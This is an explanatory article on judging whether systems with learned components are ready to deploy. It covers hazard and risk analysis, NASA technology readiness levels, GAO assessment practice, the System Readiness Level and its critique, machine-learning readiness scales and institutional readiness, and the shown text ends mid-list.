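# Judging Whether an AI System Is Ready to Deploy: Readiness Levels, Hazard Analysis and Their Limits for Learned Components

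## What a readiness judgement is, and why learned components make it harder

A readiness judgement is a decision by a company, regulator or buyer about whether a technical system is good enough to put into use for a stated job in stated conditions. Engineers have long made these judgements for missiles, airliners and chemical plants, and most of today's methods come from that work. A newer difficulty comes from learned components, which are parts of a system, usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Designers already build them into medical imaging, avionics and self-driving vehicles, according to the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025).

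### Maturity, safety and the organisation

Someone who asks whether a system is ready may mean how mature it is, how safe it is, or whether the people who will run it are prepared. People easily mistake a good answer to one of these questions for an answer to all three.

Maturity describes how far a technology has been shown to work outside the laboratory. This matters most to whoever is paying for it. The Government Accountability Office, GAO (2020), drawing on decades of reviewing federal projects for the US Congress, identified inadequately developed technology as a source of significant delays, cost overruns and performance gaps. A maturity grade, such as a level on NASA's nine-step scale, summarises the evidence that a technology works. It does not indicate who gets hurt when the technology works badly, or when it works well but is used in the wrong place.

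That is the safety question, and a product can be mature, certified and in daily service and still be unsafe. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, describes an interview with the head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about the baggage door of the DC-10 airliner, which had failed at Windsor, Ontario, and again in the Paris accident. Asked how the door could still be considered safe, the administrator replied, "Of course it is safe, we certified it."

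The organisation is the part of a system that engineers most often leave out. During tests of Atlas, an early US intercontinental missile, instruments in one silo showed dangerous oxygen concentrations. Managers continued the test against the safety engineer's advice, and a fire destroyed the missile. A better missile design would have done little to prevent the loss. The robotaxi company Waymo (2020) treats operations as a separate layer, alongside the hardware and the driving software. This layer includes a fatigue programme for the people who supervise test vehicles, plans for incidents, and engineers on call around the clock who can restrict all or part of the fleet.

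### Where the methods come from

Technology assessment began as advice to legislators. In 1967 Emilio Daddario, a US congressman, defined it as policy research that gives the policymaker a balanced appraisal of a technology's desirable, undesirable and uncertain consequences. He called it "an aid to, and not a substitute for, judgment", in a statement reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020). Congress created that office in 1972. It produced about 750 reports and papers before Congress cut its funding in 1995, when critics complained mainly that it duplicated other bodies' work. The Government Accountability Office began doing assessments in 2002, made them a permanent function in 2008 and formed a dedicated team in 2019, according to its *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021). Technology assessment covers effects on society, the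 environment and the economy, including indirect and delayed ones. A readiness judgement is much narrower, because it decides only whether one system is ready for one use.

Engineers in different industries developed the tools for the narrower decision to suit their own needs. NASA's spacecraft programmes supplied the readiness scale. Commercial aviation set a reliability target for each component and changed designs after every accident, which worked because airliner designs change slowly. Chemical companies, pushed by their insurers, developed HAZOP, a structured search through a plant's design for deviations such as too much pressure or reversed flow. Missile builders could not wait to learn from accidents. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational, and investigators traced many of the early losses to design, operations and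 management. The US Air Force published the first system safety specification in 1962, and the Defense Department followed in 1969 with MIL-STD-882, which is still in use in revised form. NASA adopted system safety after the Apollo fire of 1967 killed three astronauts.

Leveson concludes from this history that learning from past accidents suits technology that changes slowly, but that engineers have to search for hazards in advance when the technology is new and testing is limited. Learned components look more like the missiles than the airliners, both in how new they are and in how limited their testing is.

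### The vocabulary, on a garage door

Take a motorised garage door that closes by itself two minutes after a car has left.

A **hazard** is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. Here the hazard is that the garage door comes down regardless of what is underneath it. This harms nobody if the garage is empty, but may kill a child standing in the opening. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a car that does not slow down properly, where the hazard stays latent until a pedestrian is near.

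**Risk** combines the severity of a harm with its probability. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) provides a table that assigns a risk level to each combination. Severity has four categories, from Negligible up to Catastrophic, which covers any death. Probability runs from Frequent down to Improbable, with a separate level, Eliminated, for hazards that no longer exist. If a door could crush a child to death, and engineers think this is likely to happen sometime in the door's life, the severity is Catastrophic, the probability is Occasional, and the risk is High. Fitting a light beam across the opening, so that the door reverses when something interrupts the beam, may reduce the probability to Remote, which makes the risk Serious, or to Improbable, generally less than one in a million, which makes it Medium. Medium is the lowest level the table gives for a Catastrophic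 accident unless the hazard is eliminated, and warning stickers and user training do not count as eliminating it.

The table is less exact than it looks. Nolte and colleagues split the probability into three factors, which for the door are how often it starts to come down at a bad moment, how much of the time somebody is in the opening, and how often that person can still get out of the way. Nobody has measured any of these early in a design. In *An Introduction to System Safety*, Leveson (2013) accepts that subjective estimates are usually adequate at that stage and are all that anyone can have.

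**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. Someone has to accept it. The Department of Defense requires the appropriate authority to do so before the system exposes anyone to the hazard, and a representative of the users must agree when the risk is Serious or High. Since no design eliminates all risk, engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. How much risk is tolerable depends on the use. The National Academies note that it differs for the same aircraft in commercial and military service. To show how demanding the public can be, they cite the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets of 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person flying every day would go about 25,000 years on average before a fatal accident.

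**Verification** checks that the system meets its requirements, and **validation** checks that those are the right requirements for its use. Suppose the door must reverse within one second when something breaks a beam 15 centimetres above the floor. A technician can verify that with a stopwatch and a cardboard box. Validation is harder, because someone has to notice that the tail of a high pickup truck sits well above the beam, so the door can meet its requirement and still close on the truck.

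The **operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the door, it might be a private garage with a level floor, in temperatures between −20 and 40 °C. A public car park is outside this domain, and evidence from the private garage cannot establish whether the door is safe there. Small differences in conditions can also matter. Waymo says that approving its cars for residential streets with a 25 mph limit may require a different analysis from approving the same cars elsewhere.

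A **safety case** puts all of this into one argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. For the door, the claim would be that the risk of crushing somebody is tolerable in private garages. The argument would be that the beam and a limit on the motor's force together reduce the risk to that level, and the evidence would be the stopwatch results, the force measurements and the failure records of the beam's parts. A reader who disagrees can then identify the step they think is wrong.

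### From a light beam to a neural network

Now suppose the manufacturer wants to replace the beam with a camera, which would cover the whole opening, including any pickup truck in it. No engineer can write rules that turn several million pixel values into "occupied" or "clear", so the manufacturer trains a neural network to do it.

It first collects data, say 100,000 photographs of garage openings, and pays people to label each one "occupied" or "clear". The National Academies call this supervised learning, in which every data point is paired with the output the model should give. The network is a long chain of multiplications and additions, and its behaviour depends on the numbers in that chain, called weights, of which there may be millions. The weights start out more or less random. Training software runs a batch of photographs through the network, measures how far the outputs are from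 the labels, works out which way to move each weight to shrink the error, and moves every weight a tiny step that way. It then repeats this with the next batch, and after many thousands of rounds the average error on the training photographs is small.

A low error on the training photographs proves little, because a large enough network can memorise them. The company has therefore held back a test set of perhaps 10,000 labelled photographs that it did not use in training. If the network gets 9,980 of them right, its estimated accuracy is 99.8%. Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a safety engineer needs to distinguish them by severity. A false "occupied" leaves the garage open for the night, whereas a false "clear" can bring the door down on a child.

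Finally, the company fixes the weights and ships the door. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, calls such a system "learned", as opposed to "learning" systems, which keep adapting in use. Because the weights are fixed, the assessor can at least be sure that the network in the garage is the one that was tested.

The network still differs from ordinary software, and the difference affects every method above. In the old controller, a reviewer could find the line of code that reverses the motor when the beam breaks and trace it back to a requirement, but the network has no such line. Conventional aviation assurance, according to the FAA, assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, and such explanations are hard to give for a system that learned its task.

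### Four assumptions that stop holding

Classical assessment compares a system with a **complete written specification**. For the camera, the specification would say "detect any person in the opening", and the difficulty lies in defining "person". In practice, the labelled photographs serve as the specification. If none of them shows someone lying under a car with only their legs sticking out, nothing specifies what the network should do in that case.

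Older specifications had gaps too. The designers of one Atlas silo's elevator balanced its counterweights for raising a fuelled missile and never considered lowering one. The first fuelled missile to go back down fell the last five feet and destroyed the silo. Once engineers know of such a gap, they can write the missing requirement and calculate new counterweights from it. But adding the sentence about legs to the specification does not change the network. Engineers also have to find photographs of legs, retrain the network, and test whether it worked. Nolte and colleagues add that automated vehicles operate in a practically open world, where developers cannot foresee every scenario, so there will always be requirements missing from the specification.

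The lamp in a light beam fails in a known way, by burning out. Engineers know roughly how often this happens, and they wire the door so that a dead lamp counts as a broken beam and the door stays up. The camera's network can output "clear" for a child in a grey coat on a grey concrete floor even when the lens, chip and code all work correctly. No part has broken, so engineers have no failure rate to look up and no fault signal to wire to the motor.

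This assumption was already weaker for ordinary software. Leveson writes that in most software-related accidents, the software does exactly what its makers intended. The Mars Polar Lander was lost because of how the sensors in its landing legs interacted with the software that shut down the descent engines, even though each component worked as specified. A neural network adds the further problem that nobody can read through it in advance to look for the grey coat.

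Duplicating an unreliable part, the usual remedy, is also much less effective when the part is learned, because two networks trained on the same photographs may well miss the same child. Nuclear engineers faced a similar problem earlier. They could calculate very low accident probabilities because they assumed that barriers working on different physical principles would fail independently. Leveson notes that replacing physical devices with software invalidated that assumption.

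**Tests that represent use.** A manufacturer can cycle a steel spring 20,000 times at a few loads and predict with some confidence how it will behave at the loads in between, because the physics of steel is smooth and well understood. A network's test results don't support the same kind of prediction. Suppose the photographers worked from May to September. The first snowfall then brings white floors, glare and children in bulky suits, and the 99.8% doesn't measure performance on any of them. The held-out test set can't reveal the problem, because it came from the same summer. Engineers call this distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and what it meets in use. According to the National Academies, a safety case succeeds only when the system operates in environments similar to those its designers considered. "Similar" is hard to define for a learned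 component, because two garages that look alike to the installer may differ in some texture or shadow that the network's output depends on.

A small change to a conventional part usually has small, local effects. If the manufacturer swaps the door's motor for another model, it retests the motor and whatever the motor drives. But if it fixes the snow problem by adding 2,000 winter photographs and retraining, every weight in the network can shift. The new version may do better in snow but miss a person in a wheelchair whom the old version detected, even though the change had nothing to do with wheelchairs. The manufacturer therefore can't assume that the old test results hold for the new version.

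Ordinary software can also break in unexpected places after an update, but a programmer can usually trace which functions depend on the changed one and retest those. Programmers have no comparable way to trace the effects of retraining. Waymo requires a new readiness determination for any new version of its driving system, including software upgrades. Systems that keep learning in use are even harder to assess, because they change without a release at which anyone could stop and test them. The FAA wants separate assurance methods for these systems.

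The standards have been slow to address learned components. In slides published by the National Defense Industrial Association, a speaker at one of its 2023 conferences noted that MIL-STD-882E contained no guidance on machine learning and was under revision.

The garage door can still have a camera. The manufacturer can keep the light beam as well, wire it so that it can always stop the motor, and use the camera only for what the beam misses. The safety argument for a child at floor level then rests on the beam, which engineers know how to assess. Slides hosted by NASA (2024) outline an argument of this kind for aircraft, in which the architecture shows that only certain components matter at a given level of assurance. The National Academies likewise want designers to stop concentrating on an algorithm's performance in isolation. But this approach requires a simpler device that can do the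 job. A light beam can detect something in a doorway, but it can't identify a pedestrian about to step off the kerb for a car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour.

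## NASA's nine readiness levels and their use in buying technology

A technology readiness level (TRL) is a grade from 1 to 9 for how far engineers have demonstrated a technology. Stan Sadin, a NASA researcher, devised a seven-level version in 1974. The agency formally defined those levels in 1989 and moved to nine in the 1990s. *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a short NASA white paper, described all nine with examples. The scale gave planners a single measure for comparing technologies as different as a solar panel and a control algorithm.

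| Level | What engineers have to show | Example from Mankins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles | The strength of a new fibre at different temperatures |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative | Telescope sensors that use a new superconductor |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and experiment | Super-cooled hydrogen in the state that a new kind of propulsion needs |
| 4 | Parts that work together in a laboratory | Avionics algorithms on a bench, with simulated inputs |
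| 5 | Parts that work together in a relevant environment | A solar array in a vacuum chamber under artificial sunlight |
| 6 | A prototype in a relevant environment | A small working radiator on a Space Shuttle flight |
| 7 | A prototype at or near full scale, in space | The Mars Pathfinder rover, as a trial for later small rovers |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by test | A new control algorithm on the Hubble Space Telescope |
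| 9 | The finished system, proven in missions | A new artificial intelligence tool at work in mission control |

Buyers care most about levels 4 to 7, where testing leaves the laboratory. At level 4, engineers connect loose parts on a bench to test whether they work together. At level 5, they add realistic supporting equipment and test in a relevant environment, which GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) defines as one that simulates the most important and most stressing aspects of real use. For the solar array, that means vacuum, heat and light. Level 6 requires a proper prototype, tested in a relevant environment. At level 7, engineers test the prototype where the system will work, which is space for NASA and the "operational environment" for most other users.

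How much a simulation can leave out depends on the technology. Mankins's example of a radiator cools a spacecraft with liquid droplets, and whether it works depends on the combined effects of weightlessness, vacuum and temperature. No chamber on the ground reproduces all three, so the radiator has to be tested in space even to reach level 6, which costs nearly as much as level 7. Many other technologies never go through level 7, which Mankins would normally reserve for those that are both critical to the mission and relatively risky.

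Other agencies have adapted the definitions, so the same level can require different evidence. At the Department of Energy, a full-scale plant for treating radioactive waste can reach level 7 by running on substitutes for the waste, and must run on actual waste to reach level 8. The Department of Defense requires a demonstration in the operational environment at level 7.

### How a buyer carries out an assessment

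Suppose a health service wants to buy a drone to carry blood samples between clinics. The drone has a flight controller, a winch that lowers the box to the ground, and a detector that uses a camera and a neural network trained to find wires and branches. The manufacturer says the drone is ready. GAO's guide, written with help from more than 180 experts, describes how a buyer should check that claim.

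The programme manager first drafts a plan and recruits assessors, usually three to five specialists from outside the programme. The assessors decide which technologies are critical. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to perform as required, on budget and on time. The assessors work from a chart of all the product's parts and record why they left out any part. The winch and the detector are clearly critical. The flight controller has flown on other drones for years, but the assessors still have to check whether those drones were of similar weight and carried similar loads.

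Leaving technologies off the list can make the rest of the assessment unreliable. The US Army overestimated the maturity of its Crusader howitzer and failed to list all the relevant technologies. The Defense Department said one reason for the omissions was the Army's long experience with certain technologies. In 2015 the Navy left several technologies off its list for the Columbia-class submarine, a $126 billion programme. GAO concluded that Congress may not have known all the risks as it committed more money.

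Next, the assessors gather evidence for each critical technology. They read the test reports, interview the people who ran the tests, and check how much the tested item and test site differ from the final system and the place it will operate. GAO wants enough repetitions for statistical significance, so one successful flight isn't enough. If a prototype of the detector has flown many times over a field with wires strung between poles, it gets a 6, the level for a prototype tested in a relevant environment. If the evidence is insufficient, the assessors can ask for more or, in unusual cases, decline to give a grade.

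The assessors then write a report that cites the evidence for each grade, down to the chapter or page. Managers check the facts and attach a written response, including any disagreement. GAO's experts estimate that the grades stay current for only one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

A low grade doesn't end the project, but the buyer should respond by planning how to mature the technology, looking for a substitute, or changing the requirements. When the Navy began developing its P-8A patrol aircraft in 2004, none of the four critical technologies was mature, but the programme had a mature backup for each. Its contract cost still rose by $1.2 billion. GAO calls it unacceptable to discover that a technology is immature and carry on as if it will mature on schedule.

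The required level depends on policy. US law requires a demonstration in a relevant environment, equivalent to level 6, before a major defence programme enters full development, though the official in charge can waive this for national security. GAO recommends level 7, except in cases such as space, where testing in the operational environment is impractical. The detector would meet the legal requirement but not GAO's recommendation.

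### What the cost comparison shows

GAO's case for waiting rests partly on a comparison it published in 1999, which it repeats in the guide.

| Product | Levels of the new technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 to 5 | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armour submunition | 2 to 3 | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | none | none |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 | none | none |

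This pattern comes from only four products. The two that went badly were weapons with five new technologies each, and the two that went well were commercial products with three between them. The way the military buys products, or the complexity of the weapons, would explain the table about as well as immature technology does. GAO notes that the Comanche's problems had many causes, including changes in its scope and funding.

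Later programmes that relied on immature technology had similar problems. Five years and $12 billion into the Army's Future Combat Systems, 42 of its 44 critical technologies were still immature, and the programme was cancelled in 2011. A joint military and civilian weather satellite programme started with only one of its 14 technologies mature, and it ran over budget and behind schedule. GAO chose these examples to illustrate a lesson, so they can't show how often programmes with immature technology succeed, or how much money waiting would have saved. They do make the mechanism believable: a team that finds out late that a sensor doesn't work has to redesign whatever it has already built around the sensor.

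### One drone, two scores

If the assessors give the flight controller a 9, the winch a 7 and the detector a 6, the drone is at level 6, because GAO takes the lowest grade for a group of technologies, not the average.

That number doesn't measure whether the parts work together. During its test flights, the detector logged wires while a human pilot steered, and nobody has yet let the flight controller act on its output. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez, in *System Maturity Indices for Decision Support in the Defense Acquisition Process*, address this gap with a second scale, the integration readiness level, which grades each connection between two parts. At level 1, engineers have identified an interface, and at level 9, the connection has worked successfully in missions. Their System Readiness Level (SRL) combines the two scales.

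For the drone, the connection between controller and winch might earn an 8, because the two have passed their tests together. The one between controller and detector gets a 3, because the two are compatible on paper. The detector and the winch don't exchange anything, which counts as 0, and every part has a 9 for its connection with itself. These grades form a matrix:

| | Controller | Detector | Winch | TRL |
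|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller** | 9 | 3 | 8 | 9 |
| **Detector** | 3 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| **Winch** | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 |

The calculation multiplies this matrix by the column of TRLs. Every grade is first divided by 9, so that it lies between 0 and 1. Then, for each part, one multiplies each connection grade in its row by the TRL of the part at the other end, adds the products, and divides by the number of connections that aren't zero:

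- Controller: (1 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.67 + 0.89 × 0.78) ÷ 3 = 0.64
- Detector: (0.33 × 1 + 1 × 0.67) ÷ 2 = 0.50
- Winch: (0.89 × 1 + 1 × 0.78) ÷ 2 = 0.83

The average of the three, 0.66, is the drone's SRL. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez match ranges of the score to stages of a defence programme, and 0.66 falls in "system development and demonstration", two stages short of operation. The manufacturer can also use the detector's 0.50 to decide where to look for problems.

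The extra information can change the assessment. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez applied the index to a proposed robotic mission to service the Hubble telescope. All six technologies had reached at least level 6, so they would have met the legal threshold for a defence programme. But some of the connections between them were only at level 2, and the SRL was 0.48, which put the mission a stage earlier, in technology development.

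### The objection from arithmetic

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, called the index deeply flawed. Kujawski (2013), in *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, added that several major defence programmes had adopted it without adequate scrutiny of its mathematics. The problem is that readiness grades are ordinal, meaning they give an order but not the size of the gaps between grades. In a race, the runner in second place may finish a tenth of a second behind the winner or a full minute. Multiplying and averaging readiness grades therefore gives results that depend on gaps nobody has measured.

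The drone shows how this can mislead a buyer. Suppose the manufacturer can afford one upgrade. Taking the winch from 7 to 9 would raise the SRL to 0.72, while taking the detector from 6 to 8 would raise it to 0.70, so on these figures the manufacturer should improve the winch.

Now suppose somebody argues that the jump from a simulated environment to a real one is the largest on the scale, and therefore counts level 6 as a 4 and squeezes the levels below it into the numbers under 4. The levels are still in the same order, and no test result has changed. But the winch upgrade now gives 0.67 and the detector upgrade still gives 0.70, so the manufacturer should improve the detector instead of the winch. The advice changed only because of the spacing between levels, which the scale does not specify. GAO warns that moving from 3 to 4 may take a very different amount of effort from moving from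 6 to 7, and it describes the numbers on a related scale for manufacturing as just a convenient way of naming the levels.

The boundaries between stages can also be moved. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez's slides contain two versions, with production beginning at 0.80 in one and 0.68 in the other. If the boundary were 0.68, the drone with the upgraded winch would be in production, although its detector would still be at level 6 and would never have been used for steering.

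Defenders of the index reply that it is a systematic way to combine two sets of expert grades, not a measurement. They say it helps managers find weak spots and follow progress, which a list of separate TRLs does poorly. GAO reports that several development programmes have used the method successfully, though it has a much shorter track record than ordinary readiness assessments. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez also simulated a system of six technologies with uncertain expert grades, and 90% of the scores fell between 0.48 and 0.54, all within the same stage.

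The reply works if the index is used only as a warning. The detector's low score is useful, and it would be low under most reasonable spacings. But the simulation varies the grades and keeps the spacing fixed, so it doesn't address Kujawski's point. Sauser and Ramirez-Marquez also go well beyond a warning when they use the index to decide where to spend money. For the Hubble mission, they calculate that about $4 million would buy an SRL of 0.64 and about $7.7 million would buy 0.73. If a program searches for the cheapest way to gain points, its choices will depend on gaps between levels that nobody has measured.

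*Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels* (McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues, 2013) tries to repair the mathematics by deriving four properties that such an index should have. It also discusses tropical algebra, in which "adding" two numbers means taking the larger or the smaller of them. A buyer who wants only the warning can instead report the grades of the weakest part and the weakest connection side by side. For the drone, these are 6 and 3. They require no arithmetic and give the health service the information it most needs.

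### A fixed item in a known place

Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015) interviewed employees of seven organisations for *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* and identified 15 challenges in using the scale, which they grouped under system complexity, planning and review, and the validity of the assessments. The earlier drone example illustrates the complexity problem, since grading each part separately leaves out the connections between them. On validity, GAO has heard anecdotal reports of programme managers and developers influencing grades because of budgets or deadlines. This is unsurprising, since managers are judged on delivering to plan, and it is the main reason for bringing in outside assessors.

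Even with better assessors, the scale would still depend on two assumptions. The first is that the item stays the same after the test. Mankins insisted that a new engine for a launch vehicle already in service does not inherit the vehicle's level 9 and has to start again at whatever level its own evidence supports. Engineers can easily apply this rule to engines, which change every few years. But if the drone's manufacturer retrains the detector every month, each version is in effect a new engine, and the assessors would have to start over almost as soon as they finished their last report.

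The scale also assumes that engineers know which aspects of real use threaten a technology, so that they can reproduce them in a relevant environment. This works for a solar array because engineers know from physics what damages one. Nobody has a comparable list for the detector. Its designers can test it on wires in rain and at dusk, but distribution shift may come from something they never thought to vary, such as the colour of the insulation. The same problem arises even at the early levels. The evidence GAO lists for software at level 4 includes a prototype that processes "fully representative data sets", and for the detector somebody would first have to define a representative set of wires.

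## Readiness scales rewritten for machine learning

Readiness scales built for engines and solar arrays poorly suit a detector that its maker retrains every month, so researchers have begun writing scales for learned components. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) proposes one for autonomous systems in space and lists seven others, which grade areas including algorithms, data, manufacturing and human operators.

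One of the most detailed scales is the Machine Learning Technology Readiness Levels, which Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022) set out in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*. They wanted to bring the discipline of spacecraft engineering to machine learning because they thought teams rushed their products into use. But they considered NASA's full process excessive for projects outside spaceflight.

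### Ten levels, from whiteboard to monitoring

| Level | What the team does | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Works out an idea on paper | None needed |
| 1 | Tests particular properties of a model in small experiments | A sample, real or synthetic |
| 2 | Shows that the principle works in a simulated setting, and writes formal requirements | Public benchmarks or simulated data |
| 3 | Turns research code into a sound prototype | Mostly as at level 2 |
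| 4 | Demonstrates the technology in a real scenario | Real data that represent the intended use |
| 5 | Hands the technology from researchers to product engineers | As at level 4, with more people using them |
| 6 | Writes code good enough for a product | Data from new sources, and inputs altered to fool the model |
| 7 | Connects the model to existing systems | A fixed "golden" dataset for comparing versions |
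| 8 | Tests the finished system and decides whether to deploy it | Live data, while nothing acts on the model's output |
| 9 | Runs, monitors and updates the system | Records of inputs and outputs in use |

As on NASA's scale, a system gets the level of its lowest-rated part, but the requirements for each level differ. Avionics algorithms could reach NASA's level 4 on a bench with simulated inputs, whereas level 4 here requires real data. For the delivery drone's wire detector, that would mean photographs of wires near the clinics, preferably from the drone's own camera. Besides accuracy, the team has to measure what users care about, such as how often the drone stops for a wire that isn't there.

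Teams in industry often take a model that somebody else trained, adjust it on their own data and deploy it, which skips levels 5 to 7. They miss level 7 tests such as metamorphic testing, in which engineers compare the outputs for related inputs. If they flip a photograph left to right, for instance, the detector should find the same wire on the other side. They can run this check on thousands of photographs without paying anybody to label them.

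Each level ends with a review in which the team presents its results against the requirements, and the reviewers either pass the technology or list the remaining tasks. At level 0 the only reviewer is the head of the laboratory. Fellow researchers join at level 1 and engineers at level 3, and by level 8 the reviewers represent everyone with a stake in the product. Each requirement also has a risk score, which is the probability of failure multiplied by a value from 1 to 10. The score has the same weakness Kujawski found in the System Readiness Level, because nobody has measured whether a 10 matters twice as much as a 5.

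The team records all this on a card, which it updates at every level. Lavin and colleagues include one for a program that helps pathologists examine brain tissue, which was at level 4 and classified the five main brain cancers with an accuracy above 97%. The card also lists the conditions for that figure: the images in use must come from exactly the same sensor as the training images, a new image source means retraining the whole model, and a human expert must take part. A hospital with a different scanner could see from the card that the 97% doesn't apply to it.

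Lavin and colleagues expect projects to move down the scale as well as up, and they call a downward move a switchback. Engineers may find a gap while integrating components and return one of the components to research, or a review panel may send a component back because funding or priorities have changed. The process also includes planned switchbacks from level 4 to 2 and from level 9 to 4. Any change to a deployed component sends it back to level 7 or lower, and it must then pass the reviews again.

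This gives the drone's manufacturer a workable rule for its monthly retraining. Each new version drops to level 7, where engineers run it on the golden dataset and compare it with the old version before testing it again at level 8. They can automate much of this, so it costs far less than a new assessment by outside specialists. However, the golden dataset contains only the kinds of wire that someone thought to include, so a new version that has started to miss another kind can still pass every comparison.

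### The meteor cameras

In the preprint of their paper, Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2021) follow several projects through the levels. One is NASA's Cameras for Allsky Meteor Surveillance, which has recorded the night sky since 2010 with hundreds of ordinary security cameras. Scientists used to collect the hard disks, calculate the path of each streak of light and decide by hand whether it was a meteor. In 2017 a team at the Frontier Development Lab, a research programme for NASA and the European Space Agency, set out to train a model to do this.

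At level 1 the team looked through the recordings and found that they also contained satellites, clouds, the tail lights of planes, moonlit trees and the eyes of cats looking into the cameras. At levels 2 and 3 it built a rough version of the whole system so that reviewers could comment early. The level 4 panel, which included astronomers and product managers as well as machine learning researchers, pressed the team to compare the model with existing methods and to deal with an imbalance in the data, where one kind of example far outnumbered another.

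At level 5 the team built a website where anyone could view the previous night's meteors and check the model's answers. Their feedback led to a better training method at level 6. Level 7 was difficult because the model had to work with software that other organisations had started years earlier. At level 8 the team tried adding provisional labels to a decade of unlabelled recordings, which raised the scores slightly. The team sent that feature back to level 7 for the next version so the rest of the project could go ahead.

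The meteor-detection system is now at level 9, and the team watches for changes in weather, smoke and cloud. In Australia and New Zealand, fireflies and other insects have caused false detections. When the model's confidence is low, the recording can be sent to a scientist. The camera network has grown sixfold, and the project has discovered ten new meteor showers.

Lavin and colleagues give the scale much of the credit, and write that the team would probably have overlooked the data problems without its reviewers. That may be right, but a careful team might have invited astronomers to its meetings anyway, and there is no similar project without the scale to compare it with. Lavin and colleagues themselves compare the method to a pilot's checklist and warn against treating it as an autopilot.

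The firefly example matters more for safety. Lavin and colleagues accept that no team can anticipate every problem with real-world data, which is why level 9 relies so heavily on monitoring. Monitoring works for meteor detection because a false detection wastes only a minute of an astronomer's time. But a team might first learn of an unfamiliar kind of wire when the drone crashes into it.

### One detector at two levels

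A readiness level for an AI system also depends on how broad a task its makers claim it can do. Martínez-Plumed, Gómez and Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, plotted AI technologies on charts of readiness against generality. Narrow versions of a technology could reach high levels, while more general versions stayed low. Their ratings are now out of date, but they were right that a readiness level has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how general the technology is supposed to be.

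Suppose the drone's detector has spent a year in monitored service on one route between two clinics and has found every wire there in all weathers. That evidence may justify a readiness level of 9 if the manufacturer claims only that the detector works on that route. If the manufacturer claims that the same network works on any route in the country, the evidence might justify a 5, because the flights then count as a single example.

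A manufacturer can therefore raise its grade by narrowing its claim. This is honest as long as the manufacturer reports the claim with the grade. But a 9 earned on one route could appear in a sales brochure next to a promise about the whole country, so a buyer should ask for the grade and its scope together. The scope is hardest to establish for general-purpose models, whose makers don't specify a particular task.

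### Five gates for military systems

*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025), by Browne of the US Air Force and Bailey of the National Intelligence University, is about the readiness of weapons and other combat systems. A target-recognition model can reach level 7 through a successful field demonstration and still fail in fog. Browne and Bailey propose that such a system also be required to meet a minimum standard on each of five criteria.

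| Gate | What evaluators check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The system keeps to its commanders' goals, the law and the rules of engagement | A weapon that circles while looking for targets respects no-strike zones |
| Justified confidence | Test results in many conditions give good reason to trust it | An autonomous vehicle has driven in as many environments as feasible |
| Governance | Somebody oversees the system, tracks its versions and can switch it off | Staff know what to do with a doubtful output |
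| Data readiness | The training and test data cover the mission | A drone trained on summer images is not ready for winter |
| Human readiness | The operators know when to rely on the system and when to doubt it | Pilots have trained alongside an autonomous aircraft |

The gates stop a strong result on one criterion from hiding a weak one on another. Governance is a useful addition, because a model that was ready when the military deployed it can stop being ready after retraining. Human readiness covers whether operators trust a system too much or ignore it, which no test of the model alone can find.

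Browne and Bailey don't specify what standard a system must meet to pass each gate. They admit that what counts as "aligned" enough is partly a value judgement, and that governance can turn into box-ticking. When the need is urgent, they would let commanders deploy a system that only partly meets one criterion, provided someone records the shortfall and plans for it. The data gate raises the same problem the drone's assessors faced when defining a representative set of wires, and Browne and Bailey accept that representative data on future combat can be extremely hard to get.

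In an earlier study by the same group, *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments* (Browne, Pike and Bailey, 2024) combined the five criteria with the NASA levels to make the AI Readiness Level. According to the summary in *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026), the defence experts whom Browne and colleagues interviewed thought the ordinary levels were an ineffective measure for AI, and systems at TRL 9 scored as low as level 1 on the new scale.

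However, the systems that Browne and colleagues rated were hypothetical. Under a gating rule, a product that fails one criterion badly gets a low score however long it has been in service, so anyone can produce a gap of eight levels by describing a suitable product. The result shows that the two scales can rate the same system differently, but a buyer can't tell from it how often that happens with real systems.

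### Rating the institution

Trained operators are not enough if the organisation around them can't act on the system's output. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) propose rating the institution that will run the system. All three work at the Philippine education department's AI research centre and draw on two projects in a large national school system.

The first project estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, to find children who may need a health check. The team collected data and built an early model within two months. Collecting data from more schools then took over six months, because each site needed approvals and coordination, and the school calendar limited when the team could work. The system has since run in about a dozen schools.

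The second project analyses recordings of children reading aloud to identify those at risk of falling behind. It replaced an idea the team dropped because the data for it didn't exist. Before a wider launch, internal reviewers wanted limits on who could see a child's risk score, protocols against stigmatising labels, a formal route for referring children to qualified staff, and a plan for continuing the project when the leadership changed.

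From these cases, Legara and colleagues derive five things to check:

- whether approvals, training and timetables fit the way the institution works
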